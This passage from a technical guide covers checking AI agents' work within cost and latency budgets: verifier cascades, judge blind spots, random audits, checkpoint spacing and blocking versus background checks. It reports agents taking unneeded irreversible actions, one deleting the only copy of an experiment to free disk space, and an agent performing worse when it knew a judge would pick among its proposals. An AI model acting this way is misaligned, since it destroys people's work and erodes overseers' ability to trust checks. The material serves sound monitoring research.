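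| Rule | False accepts | False rejects | Cost of checks per refund | Sent to a clerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query only | 30% | 2% | 5.0¢ | 0% |
| Accept if both pass | 6% | 11.8% | 40.4¢ | 0% |
| Accept if either passes | 44% | 0.2% | 19.6¢ | 0% |
| Accept if both pass, escalate if only the query passes | 6% | 2% | 40.4¢ | 15.5% |

Requiring both checks to pass lowers the false accept rate to 6% (30% × 20%), but only about 88% of correct refunds (98% × 90%) pass both. Adding more checks rejects even more good work. Five judges that each independently reject 10% of good work would together reject 41% of it.

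Escalation avoids most of these false rejects. A refund that the query passes and the judge fails still has a 38% chance of being right, so rejecting it outright is often a mistake. Sending these cases to a clerk at $2 each adds 31 cents per refund on average. A refund that the query fails has only a 4% chance of being right, so the shop can reject it without asking anyone.

Both rules depend on the checks making different mistakes. If every wrong refund that the judge passes also passes the query, the false accept rate is 20% instead of 6%. For example, a refund on the wrong order could have the right amount in the database and a matching email. Escalation doesn't catch such a refund, because the two checks agree and so the clerk never sees it.

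### Filtering patches before a judge reads them

Choosing the best of several patches is also a cascade, but false rejects do less harm because an early stage can discard correct patches as long as it keeps at least one. *LatentSift* (Han, Jin and colleagues, 2026) starts from a workflow like R2E-Gym's. A judge model reads every candidate run and keeps the better half, then tests narrow the choice, and the judge's scores decide among the remaining patches.

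The first stage uses by far the most tokens. With 16 candidate patches per task from DeepSWE-Preview, an open coding model, it uses about 850,000 tokens per task, as many as writing the patches did.

LatentSift replaces this stage with a filter that uses the coding model's *hidden states*, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. They already exist when a patch is finished, so using them takes no extra tokens. For each step of a run, the filter averages the hidden states separately for the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and the output it got back. It measures whether each average is closer to those from 1,383 successful training runs or 1,383 failed ones, and gives later steps more weight. A run needs to look successful on all three kinds of text to score well. The filter combines this score with one from a small trained scorer and keeps the top half of the runs.

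The judge now runs only at the end, on the patches that are left after the tests. The table shows results for 16 candidates on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified:

| Coding model | Solved, judge first | Solved, LatentSift first | Verification tokens per task, judge first | Verification tokens per task, LatentSift first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-Preview | 59.3% | 60.1% | 1,035,000 | 392,000 |
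| R2EGym-32B | 46.6% | 47.7% | 600,000 | 305,000 |
| CWM | 54.2% | 54.2% | 930,000 | 467,000 |

LatentSift saves 49% to 62% of the verification tokens. It solves at most six more tasks, so the safe conclusion is that the success rate stayed the same.

A crude first filter can work because it only needs to keep at least one correct candidate. When the 16 candidates from DeepSWE-Preview included a correct patch, LatentSift kept at least one in 97.7% of cases and the judge did in 97.4%, compared with 93.2% for keeping a random half.

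The hidden states may not be necessary. Han and colleagues also tried keeping the runs with the fewest steps, which needs no judge in the first stage either. This solved 47.6% of tasks with R2EGym-32B, almost the same as LatentSift, and 58.4% with DeepSWE-Preview, about one point less than the original workflow. A team that uses a model through a commercial service usually can't read hidden states, but it can count steps, and running the judge after the tests should bring most of the saving.

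A better judge can still justify the tokens it uses. Applying DeepSWE-Preview's judge to R2EGym-32B's patches in both the first and last stages solved 49.7% of tasks, two percentage points more than LatentSift.

### Wrong answers that never get escalated

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, measured the errors that a model cascade lets through. In their cascade, a small model answers a maths problem and a second model, the verifier, reads the solution. If the verifier accepts it, the user gets the small model's answer; otherwise, a stronger model answers. The researchers compared the answers with the known solutions, which none of the models were given.

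The first experiment used one verifier, GPT-4o mini, and varied the size of the answering model on school maths problems. The verifier accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a model with 0.5 billion parameters, but 55% of those from a model with 14 billion. The rates for the three largest models, from 7 to 32 billion parameters, were too close to tell apart. Larger models seem to make subtler mistakes, which are harder for the same verifier to catch. They also make fewer mistakes, so a higher false accept rate doesn't necessarily mean more wrong answers get through in total.

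On harder maths problems with a 7-billion-parameter answering model, GPT-4o mini accepted 42% of the wrong answers, while GPT-4.1, a stronger verifier, accepted about 5%. But GPT-4.1 sent 46% of the problems to the stronger model, although only 39% of the answers were wrong. These figures imply that it rejected about 15% of the correct answers.

Even a perfect verifier would have escalated 39% of the problems in Rajput and colleagues' study, because the small model got them wrong. They therefore blame the verifier too much when they conclude that a strong one cancels the cascade's intended savings. A cascade costs *c* + *eC* per case on average, where *c* is the cost of the first stage, including its verifier, *C* is the cost of the stronger model, and *e* is the share of cases escalated. This is cheaper than using the stronger model for every case only if *c* is less than (1 − *e*)*C*. At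 an escalation rate of 46%, the first stage has to cost less than 54% of what the stronger model costs.

The most worrying result is that the cascade's true error rate can be far higher than its operators estimate. They would normally base the estimate on the verifier's own verdicts on the answers the cascade delivers. With a 7-billion-parameter model and GPT-4o mini on the school maths problems, this estimate was about 3%, while the true error rate was about 13%. The researchers then repeatedly retrained the small model on the stronger model's corrections, hoping that fewer cases would need escalation. The retraining raised the true error rate to 32%, while the estimate stayed near 3% throughout.

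No adjustment to such an estimate can fix it, because the verifier can't distinguish the wrong answers it accepts from right ones. A falling escalation rate may likewise mean either that the agent has improved or that its mistakes have become harder to detect.

The exact percentages probably won't carry over to current agents. All the tasks were maths problems with a single correct answer, the answering models came from the older Qwen2.5 family, and the researchers ran each training experiment only once. A second run could give a different path to 32%. The comparisons between verifiers involved no training, so chance affects them less, though each false accept rate comes from at most a few hundred wrong answers.

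### When the agent changes but the judge does not

Fiedler's results showed that a judge's error rates on one model's answers may not hold for another's. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested how much this matters when a team upgrades an agent. The main experiment used patches from 35 coding agents for 250 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Three judges read each task description and patch without running any code, and Li compared their verdicts with the results of the benchmark's tests.

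| Judge | False accepts, median agent | False accepts, lowest to highest agent | False rejects, median agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5–95.0% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5–90.0% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0–69.0% | 22.2% |

Some of the spread arises because the agents failed at different tasks, so Li also compared failed patches for the same task. The judges accepted those from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. The same pattern appeared in eight configurations of another coding agent, OpenHands, on the same tasks. Li's results agree with what Rajput and colleagues found in maths, but come from newer judges and more realistic work.

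The benchmark's tests are sometimes wrong, so Li had another model, GPT-5.5, review a sample of the disagreements. It disputed the test result for 23% of the failing patches that most judges had accepted. Correcting for this lowered the judges' average false accept rates by only two to four points and hardly affected the link between those rates and agent strength. Persuasive claims by the agents don't explain the link, since the judges saw only the patches. When Li added the agent's closing message to the input, false accept rates changed by at most 1.5 points on average.

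Correcting the new agent's score with the old agent's error rates increased the error. Suppose a judge passes 90% of the old agent's right patches and 60% of its wrong ones, a gap of 0.3, and half of the patches are right. The judge then passes 75% of them. The new agent also gets half of its patches right, but its wrong patches are more convincing. The judge passes 66% of those, and 78% of all the new agent's patches. The usual correction subtracts the old false accept rate and divides by the old gap, which gives (0.78 − 0.60) / 0.3 = 60%, so the apparent improvement grows from 3 points to 10.

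Across 20 pairs of agent versions and three judges, the correction raised the average error of the comparisons from 3.8 points to 19.5, and it increased the error in 59 of the 60 comparisons. The increase was so large because the judges' gaps were small, with medians between 0.19 and 0.38.

A judge can even reverse the ranking that a state check gives two agents. On τ-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4o's success rate was 9 points lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's according to the final database, but GPT-6 Sol, acting as the judge, rated it 17.8 points higher. Claude often called a tool and wrote to the customer in the same turn, which the shop's policy forbids and the database check ignores. GPT-6 Sol cited this rule in nearly a third of its rejections of Claude runs that had passed the database check. The judge was arguably right about the policy, so the team has to decide whether such a violation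 counts as a failure before it can call either check wrong.

Combining judges helped on τ-bench, where their biases partly cancelled out. When a run had to pass at least three of four judges to be accepted, the error in the comparison fell to 0.5 points in retail and 2.7 in airline. On the coding tasks, where the judges had similar biases, a majority vote of three judges was off by 4.3 points, slightly more than the average single judge.

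### Auditing accepted cases

A cascade often misses the cases that most need a second check, because it escalates only those the first check doubts. Checking the escalated cases again shows how often those doubts were wrong, but the accepted cases get no further check, so their error rate stays unknown. The remedy is to set aside part of the budget to check a random sample of accepted cases with something better, such as a clerk, a thorough set of tests, or a judge that can inspect the state. The share of errors in that sample estimates the share among all accepted cases, even if the first check is unreliable.

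Suppose the shop handles 1,000 refunds a day and accepts those that pass both the query and the judge. If the checks' errors are independent, it accepts about 553 refunds a day, of which 24, or 4.3%, are wrong. To estimate this share to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence, the shop needs a sample of:

```
n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / margin²
  = 3.84 × 0.043 × 0.957 / 0.02²
  ≈ 395 accepted refunds
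```

If a clerk reviews 20 a day, the audit takes about 20 days and costs $40 a day. The query and judge together cost $404 a day, so the audit adds about a tenth to that.

A serious problem shows up sooner. If the query and the judge share all their blind spots, as in the earlier example, 80 wrong refunds a day get through, or 13% of those accepted. The shop could audit 100 refunds over five days and raise an alarm if it finds at least nine errors. It would then have a 92% chance of detecting the problem, and about a 3% chance of a false alarm if the share is still 4.3%. A sequential test, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough, can reduce the average number of audits. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) reports 78% fewer trials with this method when testing agents for regressions.

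The shop has to audit a random sample of refunds, or at least know each refund's chance of selection and correct for it. If it audited only the cases where the judge was unsure, it would miss the judge's confident mistakes. Li simulated audits that concentrated on tasks where the judge gave two agent versions different verdicts. With 80 audited tasks, the confidence interval for the difference between the versions was 15.0 points wide, about the same as the 14.9 points from a plain random sample.

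Random audits are much better at measuring errors than at removing them. In a simulation by Rajput and colleagues, a simple classifier learned from its verifier's rejections, but 25% of the answers it delivered were still wrong at the end. Auditing 40% of the cases and training on the errors found lowered the error rate only to 22%, because the verifier already handled most of the audited cases well. Requiring four verifiers with separate blind spots to agree lowered the rate to 14%, but took four verifier calls per case.

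Small audits also can't settle close comparisons between agents. Li considers two versions that get different results on 25% of tasks and whose success rates differ by 5 points. An 80% chance of detecting that difference on future tasks would require checking both versions' results on about 778 tasks. Adding a judge's verdicts helps only a little, narrowing the confidence interval from 14.9 to 14.2 points with 80 audited coding tasks. For the shop, auditing 100 refunds after each upgrade is enough to discover that the judge is missing the new agent's mistakes, but not nearly enough to show that the new agent is slightly better than the old one.

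## Which steps of a run to check

An agent that rarely makes a mistake can still fail most long tasks. Suppose the shop's agent works out the month's refund total in 20 steps, each building on the one before, and gets 5% of the steps wrong. If one wrong step spoils the total, the run fails 64% of the time (1 − 0.95^20). If the agent halved its error rate per step to 2.5%, it would still fail 40% of the time.

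A single check at the end catches these failures, but the agent then has to start again. On average, it would need 2.8 attempts, or 56 steps, to get a correct total. Checking after every step avoids most of the repeated work but takes at least 20 checks.

### How far apart to place the checks

The best distance lies between these extremes, and *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo et al., 2026) derives a formula for it. The agent performs *k* steps, then a check tests whether the result is right. If it is, the result becomes a *checkpoint*, a point the agent can return to. If it is wrong, the agent discards its work since the last checkpoint (a *rollback*) and redoes all *k* steps.

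Let *e* be the chance that a step goes wrong, and *c* the cost of a check in units of one step. An attempt at *k* steps costs *k* + *c* and succeeds with probability (1 − *e*)^*k*. A task of *n* steps therefore has an average cost of:

```
T(k) = (n / k) × (k + c) / (1 − e)^k
```

For small *e*, checking and redoing work add roughly *c*/*k* + *ek* to the cost of each step. This sum is smallest when its two terms are equal, at *k* = √(*c*/*e*). The exact minimum is:

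```
k* = ( √(c² + 4c/β) − c ) / 2,    where β = −ln(1 − e)
```

The best whole number is one of the two neighbours of *k**.

Zhao and colleagues tried this on chains of 16 arithmetic steps, each of which multiplies a long number by a constant, adds another constant and keeps the last 16 digits. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 4.9% of the steps wrong, and a yes/no check by the same model cost 0.874 steps in tokens. The exact formula gives an interval of 3.8 steps and the square root gives 4.2, so the agent should check every 4 steps. For a chain of 16 steps, the costs are:

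| Steps between checks | Average cost, in steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 25.4 |
| 4 | 23.8 |
| 8 | 26.5 |
| 16 | 37.7 |

Resource use changes little near the best interval, so a rough estimate of *e* is good enough. If the true step error were 10%, checking every 4 steps would use only about 5% more resources than checking at the best interval.

Zhao and colleagues chose their policy on one set of chains and tested it on 100 new ones, alongside voting, step-by-step checks and other policies. Of the policies that met their target of at most 10% failures, checking every 4 steps used the fewest steps. It failed on 1 chain in 100 and used 25.2 steps on average, exactly as forecast. On a separate set of 100 chains, the model got 51 right without checks, compared with a forecast of 45%.

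The formula gives 23.8, slightly below the measured value, whose confidence interval is 24.1 to 26.4. This may be because the error rate varied sharply between the numbers in a chain, which leads to more retries than a constant rate with the same average.

The check in this test was a program that computed the right result, although the team priced it as if a model had done the checking. The test therefore supports the law's arithmetic, but the shop rarely has a program that can compute the right total.

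The law also assumes that steps fail independently and at the same rate, that a wrong result never corrects itself, that rollback uses none of the budget, and that a check uses the same amount of the budget however many steps it covers. The last assumption fails for a judge that has to read every step. If the amount it uses is proportional to the number of steps, waiting saves nothing, and the agent should check after each step. If a check uses a fixed amount *v* plus *h* per step, the formula still works with *v*/(1 + *h*) in place of *c*.

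Operators of long computer jobs have used a similar rule, J. W. Young's, to decide how often to save a job's state. His interval is longer by a factor of √2 because a crash is noticed immediately and loses half a segment on average, whereas a wrong result goes unnoticed until the next check, so the agent loses the whole segment.

### When the check makes mistakes

Zhao and colleagues also derive a law for checks that err. Here the agent checks each step *t* times and redoes it until all *t* checks accept. With *f* for the false accept rate and *r* for the false reject rate:

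```
a = (1 − e) × (1 − r)^t        the step is right and passes
b = e × f^t                    the step is wrong and passes

share of accepted steps that are wrong:   q = b / (a + b)
attempts per accepted step:               1 / (a + b)
chance that the run fails:                1 − (1 − q)^n
```

For the shop's 20 steps with a 5% step error, a check with 20% false accepts and 10% false rejects gives:

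| Checks per step | Run fails | Steps performed | Checks performed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 20 | 0 |
| 1 | 21% | 23 | 23 |
| 2 | 5% | 26 | 52 |
| 3 | 1% | 29 | 87 |

Even a mediocre check prevents two thirds of the failures. Stopping at a step's first rejection would avoid a few of the checks in the last two rows without changing the failure rates.

These rows apply only when a step's checks err independently. Two calls to the same judge don't err independently, as with the refunds, because some wrong steps are far more convincing than others. If the second call accepted the same wrong steps as the first but rejected another 10% of the right ones, the run would fail 23% of the time, slightly more often than with one check. Zhao and colleagues found that their model's yes/no check responded differently to the solver's own mistakes than to planted errors, so these would have been a poor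 guide to its real error rate. To get near the 5% in the table, the shop needs a second check that works differently, such as a database query.

Retries raise the same problem. The law assumes that attempts are independent, but an agent that misreads an instruction will often misread it again. It then repeats the mistake until the check happens to miss it.

A team without any check can have the agent perform each step several times and take the most common result. In the worst case, the number of calls per step must grow with the logarithm of the run's length and the inverse square of the right answer's lead over the most common wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues solved all 6 of their test chains with 15 votes per step, but that takes 240 calls per chain, about ten times as many as rollback.

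A perfect check removes this growth because each step needs 1/(1 − *e*) attempts on average, however long the run is. With the imperfect check from the table, a run ten times as long needs about 1.5 more checks per step and 17% more attempts to keep the same failure rate.

Frequent lightweight checks combine well with occasional thorough ones. Zhao and colleagues give an example of a 1,020-step run with a 5% error rate per step and two kinds of check. The lightweight check takes the equivalent of 0.2 steps, with a 1% false-accept rate and a 5% false-reject rate, while the thorough check makes no errors and takes the equivalent of 2 steps.

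| Policy | Cost per step | Run fails |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect check every 5 steps | 1.81 | Never |
| Two cheap checks on every step | 1.63 | Under 5% |
| One cheap check on every step, perfect check every 51 steps | 1.41 | Never |

Another way to limit compounding is to have fewer steps. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 70 chains of 16 maths problems, in which each answer feeds into the next problem. Solving a whole chain in one call gave 65 right final answers and took 1,311 input tokens per chain. A second method solved one problem per call, passed on only the answer the next problem needed, and added a yes/no check after each. It gave 70 right answers and took 3,217 tokens. The difference between five failures and none could be chance. Repeating the whole history in each call took far more tokens, 35,124, and gave 67 right answers. In an earlier set of chains, caching cut the ratio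 between repeating everything and passing on one answer from 11 to 3. Trimming what each call reads may be the easiest first step for a team that wants room in its token budget for more checks.

### Where real runs go wrong

Arithmetic chains are much tidier than ordinary agent work. In Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, human annotators marked the first mistake in 2,518 agent runs on software repair, terminal tasks and bioinformatics. For the first two kinds of task, they labelled every step:

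| | Software repair | Terminal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Step is wrong after a right step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Step is wrong after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Agent solves the task despite a mistake | 72% | 19% |

Errors are not independent, but the checkpoint law still works with this kind of dependence, because once a segment contains one wrong step, further ones change nothing. The law depends on the chance of a first mistake, and the top row gives a reasonable estimate of it. A team that used the overall share of wrong steps would overestimate *e* and check too often. If a check uses as much of the budget as a step, the law gives an interval of about 5 steps for software repair and 4 for terminal tasks.

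The recovery rates in the bottom row are a bigger problem for the law, which assumes that no run recovers by itself. Software agents often do recover, because a failing test or an error message exposes the mistake, so an intermediate check is worth less in software repair than the law implies. Terminal agents usually notice that something is wrong but get less help in fixing it. Rahman and colleagues treat these recovery rates as directional because they rest on smaller samples.

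If a judge could find the first wrong step, the agent would only have to redo the work from there. Current models are bad at this. Of six models, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on failed software runs, finding the exact step in 26.8% of them, and GPT-5.5 did best on failed terminal runs, with 32.3%. GPT-5.5 came within three steps in about half of the failed runs in each group. It found the exact step in 63% of failed bioinformatics runs, but these runs were much shorter and only 38 of them had failed.

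The models also had trouble telling whether a software run had failed at all. GPT-5.5 missed only 18% of the failed runs, but the published figures imply that it rejected about 55% of the good ones. Claude Opus 4.6 missed 68% of the failed runs and rejected about 17% of the good ones.

With checkpoints, there is no need to locate a mistake, because the agent returns to a known point whichever step was wrong. But in about 43% of failed runs, the failure built up over several weak decisions instead of one turning point. Each step may then pass a check, and the agent may drift again after returning to an earlier point.

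Training a verifier to find mistakes helps more than using a larger model. Scout, a 4-billion-parameter verifier that Rahman and colleagues trained on their annotations, located first mistakes better than the large models. Using Scout to choose among finished runs raised success from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench and from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench Verified. The Terminal-Bench gain amounts to seven or eight of 89 tasks, and most of Scout's training runs came from terminal work.

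### Checking only doubtful actions

Small models can also decide when a check is worthwhile. In the system of Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-VERIFIER*, a model with 4 billion parameters watches a coding agent:

1. The agent proposes its next action, such as a command or a file edit.
2. The small model reads the history and gives the action a score between 0 and 1.
3. If the score reaches a threshold, the agent carries out the action.
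4. If not, the agent proposes alternatives. The small model scores all the candidates, and the agent carries out the best one.

To train the small model, the researchers took steps from successful runs and had weaker and stronger models propose different actions for each. They executed each action, and GPT-5.6 scored it using the outcome. The small model learned from 30,000 of these scores to judge an action before it is executed.

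Zou and colleagues break down the cost of such a system. An unchecked run costs *x* in input tokens and *y* in output tokens. The agent compares *m* candidates at a share *v* of its steps. Repeated input costs α times the normal price, the judge's output costs β times the agent's, and better actions shorten the run by a fraction *z*.

```
cost = (1 − z) × [ x × (1 + α × v × (m − 1))     agent's input
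                 + y × (1 + v × (m − 1))         agent's output
                 + v × (x + β × y) ]             judging the candidates
       + scoring each first proposal
```

If a run costs $1, of which 80 cents is input, and there are three candidates, with α = 0.2 and β = 2, comparing candidates at every step raises the cost to $2.92, and comparing them at 5% of steps raises it to $1.10. These figures leave out the last line and any shortening of the run. Checking every step would have to shorten runs by 66% to pay for itself, but the largest reduction in the experiments was 19%.

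The table shows results on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified for agents built on two models, MiniMax-M2.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Costs are multiples of the unchecked agent's cost, and the figures after ± show the spread between repeated runs.

| Strategy | MiniMax: solved | Cost | DeepSeek: solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 75.47% ± 1.40 | 1.00 | 72.60% ± 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Pick the best of three full runs | 75.85% ± 0.87 | 3.50 | 74.30% ± 0.58 | 4.19 |
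| Every step, agent's own model judges | 75.27% ± 1.86 | 3.35 | 72.67% ± 0.90 | 3.99 |
| Every step, untrained small model judges | 76.40% ± 0.69 | 2.26 | 72.53% ± 0.70 | 2.03 |
| Doubtful steps, untrained small model | 76.93% ± 1.21 | 1.20 | 73.60% ± 0.35 | 1.17 |
| Doubtful steps, trained small model | 77.20% ± 0.87 | 1.09 | 74.27% ± 1.01 | 1.13 |

The trained model in the last row writes a short rubric for each action before scoring it. It triggered a comparison at 3.4% of MiniMax's steps and 3.6% of DeepSeek's.

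The saving compared with checking every step is large and certain, but the gain over no checks is less clear. For MiniMax, the gain is about nine tasks, little more than the spread in the unchecked agent's results, and the researchers chose the threshold using 202 of the same 500 tasks. The DeepSeek result is better evidence because they did not tune the threshold for that agent and its unchecked results varied less.

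Another trained version, which gives a score without a rubric, solved 76.93% with MiniMax, although it triggered a comparison at only 0.45% of steps, or about once in five runs. For those comparisons to explain the whole gain, roughly one in 14 would have to turn a failure into a success. That is possible, but luck probably played a part.

The reported costs also leave out the small model, which has to read the history at every step. If its tokens cost a twentieth as much as the agent's, one reading per step would add about 4 cents to the $1 run, equal to nearly half of the 9% overhead reported for MiniMax. The version with a rubric makes two calls per score.

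In a preliminary study with five candidates per comparison, a larger model sorted MiniMax's steps into phases, and the agent compared candidates only in some of them:

| Steps with a comparison | Share of steps | Solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing steps | 4% | 76.6% | 1.29 |
| Validation steps | 33% | 76.4% | 1.97 |
| Repair steps | 9% | 76.2% | 1.35 |
| Exploration steps | 41% | 76.0% | 1.68 |
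| All steps | 100% | 76.0% | 2.32 |
| Every fifth step | 21% | 75.0% | 1.39 |

Checking only the closing steps did best, and checking every fifth step did slightly worse than the unchecked agent's 75.5%. But each row comes from a single run over the 500 tasks, and the gap between the best and worst rows is only eight tasks. The costs also exclude running the model that sorted the steps.

In that study, the agent solved only 69% to 70% of the tasks when it knew that a judge would choose among its proposals and was told to offer varied ones. That difference is too large to dismiss as noise. The agent's behaviour changed most as it moved from exploring the code to repairing it. A check of this kind probably works best if the agent doesn't plan around it.

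### Checking the nodes of a workflow

Some agents follow a *workflow*, a graph in which each node is a model call or a tool call that passes its output to later nodes. In the shop, one node might read the refund policy, another the order, a third might combine the two, and the last might write the reply. *Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) measured which nodes do the most damage when they go wrong.

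They ran each workflow normally, then planted a fault in one node, reran everything after it and recorded how much the final accuracy fell. Each fault changed the node's instructions, removed information passed from earlier nodes or replaced the node's output with a wrong one. The mix of faults followed an earlier study of how agents fail in practice. The experiments covered more than 100 workflows and 15,000 traces.

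Faults in the final node did the most harm, since no later node could correct them. Faults in the first node came second, because misreading the task affects every later step. Later nodes often corrected faults in middle nodes, but faults in middle nodes that combine many inputs did more harm than those in other middle nodes. The number of nodes that used a faulty output had little effect on the harm.

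Sherlock therefore checks the final node first, then the first node, then the remaining nodes in order of their number of inputs, until the budget runs out. With the same budget, this order gave more accurate results than placing checks evenly or at random.

The experiment measured the damage from a fault but not how often each node produces one, and a team needs both to decide which node to check first. If the shop's last node fails 1% of the time and spoils the reply in 80% of those cases, it spoils 0.8% of replies. If a middle node fails 10% of the time and spoils the reply in 20% of those cases, it spoils 2%, so it is the better one to check first.

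Sherlock also chooses what kind of verifier to attach to a node. The options include having the model revise its own answer, asking a larger model for a critique, taking a majority vote, using a judge and staging a debate between models. Each gets a score:

```
score = accuracy gain − λ × cost
```

The weight λ is how much accuracy the team would give up to save one unit of cost. Suppose a critique adds 8 points of accuracy for 2 units and a debate adds 10 points for 10 units. With λ = 0.5, the critique scores higher, at 7 (8 − 0.5 × 2) against 5 for the debate (10 − 0.5 × 10). With λ = 0.1, the debate scores higher, at 9 against 7.8. The value of a check for the refunds is calculated the same way, with money in place of accuracy. Sherlock trains a small model to predict from a node's prompt which verifier will score best.

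This choice matters because the most expensive verifier cost 53 times as much as the unchecked call, and higher cost did not reliably bring higher accuracy. Ro and colleagues report that Sherlock raised accuracy by an average of 18.3% over no checks, with verification costs 26% lower than those of a method that searches for a good workflow. Sherlock also saves time by running later nodes while a check is pending. The main model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which is far weaker than the models current agents use, so a team should measure the gains again with its own model.

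### Even and uneven spacing

The checkpoint law implies that checks should be evenly spaced, but even spacing did worse in both Sherlock's experiments and Zou and colleagues' preliminary study. These results are compatible because they concern different situations.

In the law, a check after step 5 tests the outcome of all five steps. In Zou and colleagues' study, a comparison at every fifth step judged only that step's action. Checking single actions at even intervals therefore has no particular advantage, and it is better to choose the actions that matter. The law applies much better to a check that covers everything since the last checkpoint, such as a test suite or a state query.

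The law also assumes that all mistakes are equally likely and harmful, while Sherlock's workflows could repair some mistakes and not others. Even spacing is still a sensible default if a team knows only that the step error lies within some range. Zhao and colleagues prove that the amount of work then lies between the law's values for the two ends of the range. With step errors between 3% and 8%, checking every 4 steps in their 16-step chain would take between 22 and 27 steps' worth of work.

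A team that knows the error rate of each step can calculate a schedule that spaces checks unevenly. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) calculate such a schedule for people who supervise an agent. They watched eight people supervise an agent and found a recurring sequence. The person looks at the result and, if it is wrong, searches the history for the first wrong step, tells the agent how to correct it and waits while the agent redoes the rest.

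Their method works backwards from the end of the task. For each possible pair of a confirmed step and the next confirmation, it adds up:

- the time to confirm the result;
- if the result is wrong, the time to review the steps up to the first mistake and redo the work from there, weighted by the chance that the first mistake is at that step;
- the expected time for the rest of the task.

It then keeps the next confirmation with the lowest total. The total leaves out the time to explain a correction, because the person has to correct every mistake no matter when it is found.

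In a published example, five steps succeed with probabilities of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%, and confirming, reviewing and redoing a step each take one unit of time. After the person confirms step 1, the schedule places confirmations after steps 2 and 3, and the agent then runs to the end. If the agent's plan changes after a correction, the method recalculates the schedule for the remaining steps.

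Zhou and colleagues tested such schedules with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Scheduled confirmations cut task completion time by 13.54% compared with a single confirmation at the end, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. The experiment did not include evenly spaced confirmations, so the benefit may come from having any intermediate checks at all.

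The method also assumes that people always recognise a wrong result and find its cause. In the earlier observations, they failed to identify an error in 5 of 40 trials. In three of those, they saw that the result was wrong but overlooked the first mistake, partly because they expected the agent to correct itself later.

All of these schedules rely on being able to redo the work, which is impossible after some actions. Rahman and colleagues audited their runs and found 65 unsafe actions, none of them necessary for the task and three quarters of them irreversible. In one run that counted as solved, the agent had freed disk space by deleting the only copy of a long experiment. A simple text search missed 77% of the unsafe actions, so a list of forbidden commands would not have been enough. The shop's agent can recalculate a refund total repeatedly, but it should check the amount and the recipient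 before every payment, regardless of the schedule.

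## Latency: checks that block, run alongside or come afterwards

A check that runs before every payment makes the customer wait, and its token count is a poor guide to how long. Three 3-second judge calls take 9 seconds in sequence but 3 seconds in parallel, and use the same number of tokens either way. A test suite in a container may use no tokens and still take minutes. The shop therefore needs separate budgets for spending and delay.

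Latency and computation can even move in opposite directions. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports this for a system called SpecAgent, in which a small model drafts the agent's steps and a large model reviews them. On four sets of tasks, runs took 41% to 69% of the time the large model needed alone, while estimated computation rose by 30% to 87%. This is possible because a model can read a long text in one pass but has to write its own text one token at a time.

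### The critical path

How long a run takes depends on its *critical path*, the longest chain of steps where each step must wait for the one before it. A single model or tool call typically takes between a few hundred milliseconds and tens of seconds (Fareed, 2026, *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows*).

Suppose the shop's agent takes 6 seconds to look up an order and decide on the refund, 2 to make the payment, 5 to edit the tracking sheet, 6 to write the email and 1 to send it. Without checks, the run takes 20 seconds. The table shows how long it takes if a single check holds up the next step:

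| Check | Holds up | Time | Tokens | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule on the payment call | Payment | Microseconds, as in NOMOS | 0 | 20 s |
| Query for the new refund | Editing the sheet | 0.5 s | 0 | 20.5 s |
| Test of the sheet's formula in a container | Writing the email | 30 s | 0 | 50 s |
| Judge reads the email | Sending the email | 3 s | 2,000 | 23 s |

If all four checks block, the run takes 53.5 seconds. Most of the extra time comes from the formula test, although the email doesn't depend on the formula. If the test runs while the agent writes the email, the customer gets the email after 23.5 seconds, and the shop knows after 43.5 seconds whether the formula works. The run uses the same number of tokens either way. With the test running alongside, speeding it up would give the shop the result sooner but wouldn't make the email arrive any earlier.

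### Three timings

A check can block the next step, run alongside later work, or wait until the run is over, but only a blocking check can reliably stop an action.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users attach their own checks, called hooks, to events such as tool calls. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, the agent waits for hooks to finish by default, and a hook that runs before a tool call can block the call and give the agent a reason. Users can also run a hook in the background, for example to start a test suite after every file edit. A background hook can't block an action, because the action has already happened, and the agent normally receives the result on its next turn. With another setting, a failed test wakes the agent immediately.

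By default, OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, instead starts checks on the user's request at the same time as the agent. This saves time, but according to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, the model may already have used tokens or run tools when a check fails. A shop that kept this default could pay a refund before the check rejected the request. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends blocking checks when starting the agent would be too risky or expensive, and a pause for approval before actions such as cancellations. It also recommends placing a check next to the tool that makes the change, because checks on the user's request run only for the first agent in a chain.

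A check after the run doesn't delay the customer, and it can read the whole trace. This matters for requirements that span many steps, since Dantas and colleagues found that monitoring during a run gives guarantees only for single steps or short stretches. However, a check after the run can only detect a wrong refund, not prevent it. It also needs a process that outlives the agent. When Claude Code runs without an interactive session, it kills any background hooks still running at the end, so a slow test may never return a result.

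### Reversible and irreversible actions

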